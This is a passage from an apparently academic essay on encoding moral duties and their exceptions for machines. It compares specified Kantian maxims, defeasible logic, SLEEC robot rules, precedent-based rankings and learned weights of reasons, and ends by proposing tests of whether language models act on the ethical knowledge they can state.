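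A rule with variables also stands for many rules. Maher treats "whoever promises someone to come must go" as shorthand for every instance of it, so among 1,000 people it stands for 999,000 rules, one for each ordered pair. The program is therefore fast for the size of its rule base, but that rule base is very large. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020), which presents a newer logic of this family, likewise reports that inference takes linear time for propositional theories (those without variables) but exponential time for arbitrary ones.

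### Proving that a maxim passes

Specification also requires work before any query, because somebody has to test each maxim. In Singh's system, that means finding a proof in higher-order logic, whose statements can generalize about people, worlds and maxims. No program can decide, for every statement in such a logic, whether it is provable. The prover may find a proof that a maxim fails, or a tool like Nitpick may find a small model in which it doesn't, but both may run on without a result. Because permissions rest on finding no contradiction, a builder whose search runs out of time can't tell whether the maxim is permissible or the contradiction is hard to find.

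The builder tests each maxim once, and afterwards the machine can look up the verdict. The problem is worse when a machine has to test a new maxim on the spot, for example while someone is drowning, because nobody can say in advance how long the test will take.

Defeat can still require many proofs if its priorities must have a Kantian justification. A single line that ranks 20 exceptions above 50 duties settles 1,000 pairs. If the builder accepts a defeater only when the maxim of ignoring it fails the test, there may be 1,000 maxims to test, so using 70 rules reduces the writing but not the number of proofs. One argument can sometimes cover many pairs. Walking past a dying person fails the test because everyone has an interest in being rescued, and that holds whether the person walking past is keeping a lunch date or returning a library book. It doesn't hold if they are delivering medicine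 that another person needs to survive, so the builder still has to look for duties that the general argument misses.

### Rules with "unless" for robots

Some researchers have already written duties with exceptions for machines. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to write SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they should respect. Its example is a robot that helps people dress at home. The people affected, along with carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers, choose the relevant principles, match them to what the robot can do, write a first rule and then look for ways it could go wrong.

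The first rule, based on respect for the user's autonomy, is that the robot opens the curtains when told to. This threatens privacy, so the group adds "unless the user is undressed", in which case the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But refusing could badly upset someone, so they add "unless the user is highly distressed", in which case the robot opens the curtains after all. At each step the group decides which principle matters more in that setting. Townsend and colleagues call these "unless" clauses defeaters, an idea they take from Horty, but they also call their approach specificationist because it refines general principles for a particular context. The finished rule contains its exceptions, as a specified maxim does, but its authority comes from the group's judgment rather than a universalization test.

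Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate these rules into classical logic. They first have to settle what "unless" means. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" might seem to imply that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome, but someone could add without contradiction that she may then join remotely. They therefore read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", and let the words "in which case" supply what happens if B is true. The curtain rule becomes three strict conditionals:

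- If the user asks and is dressed, the robot must open the curtains.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, the robot must keep them closed and explain why.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, the robot must open them.

A chain of n exceptions gives n + 1 conditionals. Each conditional repeats the conditions before it, so the total length grows with the square of the rule's length. A rule with 20 exceptions becomes 21 conditionals containing 251 conditions. This is far fewer than a million because each exception modifies only the one before it.

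The same feature can cause mistakes when exceptions are independent. Suppose a builder writes, "When I have promised, I go to lunch, unless my friend has called it off, in which case I needn't, unless someone is dying, in which case I help." On this translation, the emergency matters only if the friend has called off the lunch. If the friend hasn't, the first conditional, "if I have promised and my friend has not called it off, I go", applies, and the machine goes to lunch instead of helping the dying person. Troquard and colleagues mention another way of bracketing the clauses, under which a later exception overrides everything before it, and this gives the right answer here. The choice of bracketing makes no difference to the curtain rule, since the robot opens the curtains for a distressed user whether or not the user is dressed.

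Troquard and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of SLEEC rules entails an obligation is coNP-complete, even if every condition and obligation is a simple statement or its negation. The check takes only polynomial time (a fixed power of the input's length) if all the conditions are negated statements and all the obligations are unnegated ones, but they call such restrictions drastic. The worst cases require many statements whose truth is unsettled. If the robot's sensors have determined whether each condition holds and the obligations are plain, a program can read through the conditionals once and collect the duties.

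They also ran the curtain rule in Prolog and in clingo, a solver for answer set programs, and got the expected result in each case they tried. For an undressed but highly distressed user, the only answer set contained the duty to open the curtains. The test covers one rule and includes no running times, so it is little evidence of how the method would perform in a robot with hundreds of rules. The code also handles missing information differently from classical logic, in which no duty follows if the robot doesn't know whether the user is dressed or distressed. In clingo, "not dressed" is true whenever nothing establishes that the user is dressed, so a broken camera leaves the curtains closed unless the robot detects distress. If the programmer had stored "undressed" instead, a broken camera would lead the robot to open them.

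### Adding an exception later

Suppose a builder with fifty duties discovers a 21st exception that applies to all of them. Under specification without shared definitions, the builder has to edit and retest all fifty maxims. If the maxims share a definition of "excused", the builder edits only that definition, but still has to retest all fifty maxims because their meaning has changed. Under defeat, where exceptions override general rules, the builder adds one rule and gives it a place in the ordering.

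Dennis and Perea del Olmo, in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, present this as a main advantage of defeat. They added a notion of "ought" to defeasible logic and implemented it in Prolog. In one of their examples, the rules include that people ought to get vaccinated against Covid-19 and that unvaccinated people ought not to go to work or to the pub. Separate entries exempt people with a medical reason not to be vaccinated from the first duty, and key workers from the ban on work. Given two unvaccinated women, the program concludes that both ought to wear a mask and stay away from the pub. It also concludes that one ought to get vaccinated and stay away from work, but it exempts the other, a key worker with such a medical reason, from both duties. They argue that people can follow these rules more easily because no rule has a long list of exclusions, and that exceptions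 are easy to add when guidance changes quickly.

Their second example suggests that adding exceptions can take more work. An 88-year-old woman with anemia refuses treatment that she may need to survive, and the program has to work out what her doctor should do. This situation took 12 rules and seven priorities. Six of those priorities involve the defeater for her refusal, which the builders ranked above five rules one at a time and below a sixth. A new exception in such a system may therefore need several new priorities, and the builder has to find the right ones.

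The format leaves out the order of actions. With no information about consent, the program recommends, in no particular order, that the doctor obtain consent, examine the woman, treat her and consult her next of kin, though consent has to come first and the examination depends on it. The program gives the same advice after she refuses, because the anemia casts doubt on her ability to decide. If she has also refused in a living will, it recommends nothing. Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest combining their logic with one for actions and plans, which would make the rules more expressive but probably harder to query. Their Prolog program searches for proofs by backtracking, so Maher's linear bound does not automatically apply to it.

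### Exceptions that nobody has listed

All these counts are for a builder who knows the exceptions and wants a short way to write them down. Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, in *Know your exceptions*, call this simplified knowledge and distinguish it from incomplete knowledge, where we can't explain every exception because we don't know enough. Better notation helps only with simplified knowledge.

Researchers in artificial intelligence call the other difficulty the qualification problem, a name that goes back to John McCarthy. For almost any practical rule, nobody can list all the conditions that must hold for it to apply. The promiser should go to lunch unless someone is dying, the friend has called it off, the restaurant has burned down, the police have closed the road, or the friend turns out to be an impostor, and it is always possible to add another reasonable exception.

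Sacco and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma, which they take from philosophers' work on scientific laws that hold only "other things being equal". If the builder lists the known exceptions and states the rule strictly, the rule will probably be false, because any omitted exception is a counterexample. If the builder adds "unless something interferes", the rule becomes nearly trivial. Holton made the same point about "unless there is reason not to".

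Nonmonotonic logics replace the list of exceptions with a condition that the machine can check, such as consistency in Reiter's logic. In McCarthy's circumscription, the builder writes "if I have promised and nothing is abnormal, I go", and the machine assumes that there are as few abnormal cases as the facts allow. With either method, the machine can decide to go to a promised lunch without first proving that the restaurant is standing and the road is open.

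But these logics only let a machine act on an incomplete list of exceptions; they don't supply the missing ones. A machine that uses circumscription treats the dying stranger as an abnormal case only if its rule base connects danger to life with not going to lunch. Otherwise it assumes that the case is normal and goes to lunch, just as a machine with a specified maxim does when the maxim doesn't mention danger. Townsend and colleagues admit that nobody can be sure of having found every defeater, and they sensibly advise rule writers to continue until further refinement no longer increases their confidence.

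## How does a machine take on an exception it was not given?

People often discover a missing exception when somebody objects to what a machine has done. Suppose the promiser wakes up on the day of the lunch with a contagious illness and asks a machine for advice. The rule base covers promises, cancelled lunches and people who will die without help, but not infection. The machine recommends going, whichever method its builder used. The friend falls ill and complains, and the builder has to add an exception.

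### Two ways to add the missing exception

Under specification, the builder writes a new maxim: "When I have promised to meet a friend for lunch and I am contagious, I will stay away in order not to infect my friend." It would still protect people's friends if everyone acted on it, so it passes the universalization test. Staying away is therefore permissible, but it is a duty only if the test rules out the maxim of going while contagious in order to keep one's word. The argument that this maxim fails is strong for a dangerous disease, because everyone's ability to act at all would be threatened if everyone spread it, but weak for a cold, because people can carry out their projects in a world full of colds. The exception should therefore cover only dangerous infections, so the builder adds that condition to the maxim of going to lunch and tests the result again.

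Under defeat, the builder leaves δ1, the default for keeping the promise, unchanged. The builder adds δ6 = F → ¬G, which says that a contagious promiser (F) does not go, and ranks it above δ1. When P and F are both among the facts, {δ6} is the only stable scenario, so the advice changes to not going. This takes a minute, but nothing in the procedure prompts the builder to ask how serious the illness must be, so a builder in a hurry might write a rule that cancels lunch even for a cold.

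A broadly worded exception can also interfere with other rules. Suppose the new entry says that anyone with a dangerous infection stays at home, and the promiser learns that a neighbor will die without help. If this rule and the rule to help are both strict, they contradict each other, and a program can find the conflict in advance by checking whether both could apply at once. If they are defaults, the theory has two extensions instead of a contradiction, and in one of them the promiser stays at home while the neighbor dies. A program could list the unranked pairs of defaults, but default logic allows such pairs, so the builder has less reason to look for them.

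With either method, a person noticed the infection, judged that it mattered, and put it into words. Several research groups now try to collect such judgments from people's decisions about particular cases.

### Rankings built from people's decisions

*Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) describes a method, published by Canavotto and Horty the year before, that is modeled on how common-law courts decide cases. People decide cases one at a time, and the system builds a ranking of reasons that later decisions must respect, as in Horty's priority model of precedent. Nobody has to write the whole rule base in advance, and different people can contribute to it. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), the report of a research seminar, summarizes this work and gives a robot childminder as a possible application.

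Suppose such a robot has promised a child a trip to the playground. Let p be the fact that it promised, and w the fact that the day is warm. Both favor going. Let r be the fact that it is raining, and c the fact that the child has a cough. Both favor staying home. On Monday, in situation {p, r}, the child's mother tells the robot to go, because of the promise. On Tuesday, in {p, r, c}, the father tells it to stay, because of the cough. The ranking now contains {r} < {p} and {p} < {c}.

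The robot can use this ranking when it is alone with the child. On a dry day with a cough, {p, c}, going because of the promise would add {c} < {p}, which contradicts the father's decision, so the robot must stay. On a warm day with a cough, {p, c, w}, the method allows the robot either to stay because of the cough or to go because of the promise and the weather together, since nobody has ranked that combination below a cough. A careful builder would have the robot ask a parent in that case.

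The parents can also introduce a reason that isn't on the robot's list of factors. If the child comes home with a broken leg, the robot considers only the promise and sets off. When a parent stops it and gives the leg as the reason, the builder can add a new factor, x, and the decision adds {p} < {x} to the ranking. The robot therefore learns the exception only after a person has noticed it, but nobody has to work out how the new factor compares with every other reason.

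### When the people disagree

Suppose the grandmother, who hasn't heard about Tuesday, faces {p, c} and tells the robot to go because it promised. Her decision adds {c} < {p}, which conflicts with the {p} < {c} that the father's decision had already added. Since Horty's model requires the set of cases to stay consistent, it would now forbid every decision, including decisions about rain.

Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, studies a repair Horty had suggested, under which a new decision is permissible if it adds no new inconsistency. The table shows how this rule applies to the robot.

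| Situation | After the parents' decisions | After the grandmother's decision |
|---|---|---|
| {p, r}: promise, rain | Must go | Must go |
| {p, c}: promise, cough | Must stay | May do either |
| {p, c, w}: promise, cough, warm day | May do either | Must go |
| {p, r, c}: promise, rain, cough | Must stay | Must stay |

The family's disagreement about coughs doesn't affect what the robot does about rain alone. On days with both rain and a cough, the father's decision still holds, because the grandmother never dealt with that combination. Canavotto proves that, however inconsistent the earlier decisions are, at least one decision is always permissible and the model never requires two opposite decisions in the same situation.

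Canavotto also shows that a program can check a decision quickly. With m factors on one side and n on the other, comparing every possible reason on one side with every possible reason on the other takes 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ comparisons, which is more than a million when each side has ten factors. Canavotto's shortcut takes at most one comparison for each earlier case decided the other way and two for each case decided the same way. With 300 cases decided the other way and 200 decided the same way, that is at most 700 comparisons.

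The third row of the table shows a weakness. Before the grandmother's decision, the robot was free to choose whether to take the child out on a warm day when the child had a cough. Afterwards, it must take the child out. If she was wrong about coughs, her mistake has created a duty. The repair limits the effects of the contradiction but doesn't identify which decision was mistaken, so somebody still has to review the cases and delete bad ones.

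The parents would probably rather say "ill" than list coughs, fevers and rashes. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023), defend a version of the model with intermediate factors, which lie between the basic facts and the issues that decide a case. If illness were such a factor, a parent could decide that a rash counts as illness, and the family's earlier decisions about illness would apply to it.

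### Agents that learn from correction

These rankings determine which option a robot should choose, but the robot also has to learn how to act. Many do this through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn a reward. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes adding a "shield" to such a program. The shield contains defaults and a priority ordering in Horty's style, and removes every action the ordering makes impermissible. The program then chooses among the remaining actions by expected reward. In the lunch case, the shield would remove "walk on", and the reward would affect only how the promiser helps.

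The proposal also includes an algorithm that updates the defaults and their ranking when a person gives feedback on a case. *Acting for the Right Reasons* therefore treats an exception as a correction to the reasons rather than a change to the reward, which makes the update easier to check. If a builder only lowered the reward for walking past injured people, it would be hard to tell whether the program had learned to help them or only to avoid the street where it was corrected. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops this kind of agent further by adding a separate module for ethical reasoning, whose conclusions the agent's behavior has to match.

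### Learning weights instead of rankings

A ranking shows which of two reasons is stronger but not by how much, so it gives no natural way to add up several weak reasons. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) gives each reason a numerical weight. Other facts can change that weight. An amplifier raises it, an attenuator lowers it and an undercutter reduces it to zero.

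In their example, your mother gave you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Your hungry niece is sitting next to you, and you know that she stole a toy from another child today. Your promise and your own pleasure each count 2 for eating the cake. Your niece's hunger counts 3 and her pleasure 2 for giving it to her, while the theft counts 3 against. If you then learn that your niece regrets the theft, its weight falls from 3 to 1, and if your mother releases you from the promise, the promise counts for nothing.

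| New facts | Eating it | Giving it away | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | Eat it |
| Regret only | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | Either |
| Release only | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | Either |
| Both | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | Give it away |

Neither new fact alone makes giving the cake away a duty, but the two together do. A builder who used only rankings would have to add a separate priority for that combination.

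The system uses a genetic algorithm to learn the weights from cases whose right answers people already know. The algorithm starts with ten candidates, each a complete list of weights between 0 and 5, and scores each by the number of training cases in which it permits exactly the right options. It keeps high scorers, combines parts of some lists to make new ones, changes one weight at random and repeats this for 100 rounds.

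Alcaraz and colleagues tested the system on artificial data. They generated a random network of considerations with known weights, derived the permissible options in 500 cases, and then hid the weights. The program trained on 200 cases and predicted the other 300. It was correct about 90% of the time with 50 considerations and well above 80% with 100. They also tried four formulas for combining weights, and accuracy with 50 considerations ranged from 90.3% to 94.7% when the same formula produced the data and the predictions.

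Alcaraz and colleagues next corrupted the training data, replacing the right answer with a random one in up to 40% of the cases. Accuracy hardly changed, so they suspected that much of it came from the structure of the network. To test this, they gave every consideration the same weight, 2.5, without any learning. The program was still right 62.0% to 72.6% of the time, depending on the formula. Learning the weights therefore added about 22 to 28 percentage points. They put the contribution at 30 to 40 points, which is closer to the gap between equal weights and perfect accuracy.

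The program resists noise because random errors pull the weights in no particular direction. But people often make the same errors, and those do shift the weights. If everyone who labels the cases overrates convenience, the program will learn too high a weight for convenience and still predict their answers very well.

These results matter for unforeseen exceptions because the program received the structure of the network in advance: which facts were reasons, which options they favored and which facts could undercut them. Training could not have given infection a weight if nobody had included it. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that experts such as professional ethicists could supply the structure, so here too a person has to notice the exception.

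The system also gives an individual decision less force than Canavotto's model does. If no list of weights fits every training case, the program keeps the one that fits most of them, so it may not follow the father's decision about the cough. In Canavotto's model, the robot must follow that decision when the same situation recurs, unless another decision conflicts with it. A builder who distrusts individual judgments therefore has some reason to prefer the weights, while one who wants a single serious correction to take effect at once has reason to prefer the ranking.

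GenEth, an earlier system by Anderson and Anderson, learns general principles from experts' verdicts and expresses those principles in a logical language that people can read. But as Alcaraz and colleagues point out, somebody has to remove contradictions from its data first.

### Could learned priorities be Kantian?

None of these methods requires a universalization test, so the priorities they produce are only as Kantian as the decisions people feed in. Suppose the father tells the robot to stay at home because he would like company while he watches football. If no earlier case conflicts with this decision, the piecemeal method accepts it and ranks his wish above the promise. The robot must then break its promise whenever he wants company and the other facts are the same.

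The method partly resembles Kant's demand for universality, because whoever decides a case has to give a reason that counts again when the same facts recur, even if the result is then unwelcome. This resembles Korsgaard's provisional universality, because a later exception needs a new reason. But the method requires only consistency, which a parent who always puts football before promises would satisfy.

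A builder could make the method Kantian by testing the maxim behind each decision before the decision enters the ranking. The father's decision about the cough becomes the maxim "When I have promised a child an outing and the child is ill, I will put it off to protect the child's health." This maxim passes, but the builder can rank the cough above the promise only if the maxim of going anyway fails. The father's decision about football becomes the maxim of breaking a promise whenever something more enjoyable comes up. This maxim fails for the same reason as the maxim of missing a lunch because it has become inconvenient, so the builder would reject the decision.

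Such a test is easier to add to a ranking than to a set of weights. Each entry in the ranking comes from a particular decision with a stated reason, so a builder can ask whoever made the decision what they were trying to achieve and write the maxim. A weight of 2.7 for promises comes from hundreds of cases and doesn't reflect any one person's purpose, so the builder could test only the verdicts the weights produce.

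Adding weights also conflicts more directly with Kant's views. In the cake example, your pleasure in eating counts as much as your promise, whereas Kant allows no exception to a perfect duty for the sake of inclination. Trivial reasons can also add up to outweigh a serious one. If saving a life has the maximum weight of 5, six trivial reasons of weight 1 can outweigh it. A builder can block this with undercutters that reduce trivial reasons to zero whenever a life is at stake, but the training cases don't supply them, so the builder has to put them into the network and justify them.

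### Rules that people have already written

Many of the rules a machine has to follow already exist in ordinary language, and one document can treat exceptions in several ways. The seminar report edited by Ciabattoni and colleagues summarizes work by Louise Dennis, Joe Collenette and Michael Fisher on formalizing the UK Highway Code. The code separates rules that drivers legally "must" obey from those they "should" obey. Other rules, such as being considerate to other road users, rely on norms that the code doesn't spell out. The code also permits some things that would normally be wrong, such as driving at night without headlights in well-lit areas.

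We naturally treat "should" as a default and "must" as strict. Suppose the promiser is driving to lunch and sees an injured cyclist on a road where drivers should not stop. The cyclist's danger can outweigh that rule without any change to its wording. If the rule were that drivers must not stop, the machine would need a written exception for emergencies, and without one it would drive past or break the law. The machine could also go wrong with permissions. If it took the permission about headlights as settling the matter, it would leave them off even when a pedestrian was hard to see, although the permission means only that the driver breaks no rule by leaving them off.

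Translating such texts by hand is slow. AXAIS, a project led by Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis and supported by the Vienna research fund WWTF, aims to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that machines can use and people can check. It combines language processing with legal reasoning and, much like the piecemeal method, aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions. A machine could then start with the written code and learn from drivers' or judges' decisions where the code has gaps.

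A language model can skip the translation and work from the text itself, but understanding an exception doesn't guarantee acting on it. In a 2023 talk at the same seminar, Jan Broersen argued that systems like ChatGPT can answer ethical questions but don't base their behavior on that knowledge, and that the methods developers use to restrict their behavior do little to connect the two. He was discussing the models of the time, and the summary of his talk presents an argument without measurements, but his concern is still a good guide to testing. A model that correctly explains why the promiser should miss lunch might send them to the restaurant anyway when managing their calendar. An experiment on exceptions should therefore give a model each case twice, once as a question and once as a task. It could also compare specification with defeat by giving one copy of the model maxims with the exceptions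 written in and another copy general duties with a ranking, then testing both on a case that neither text mentions.
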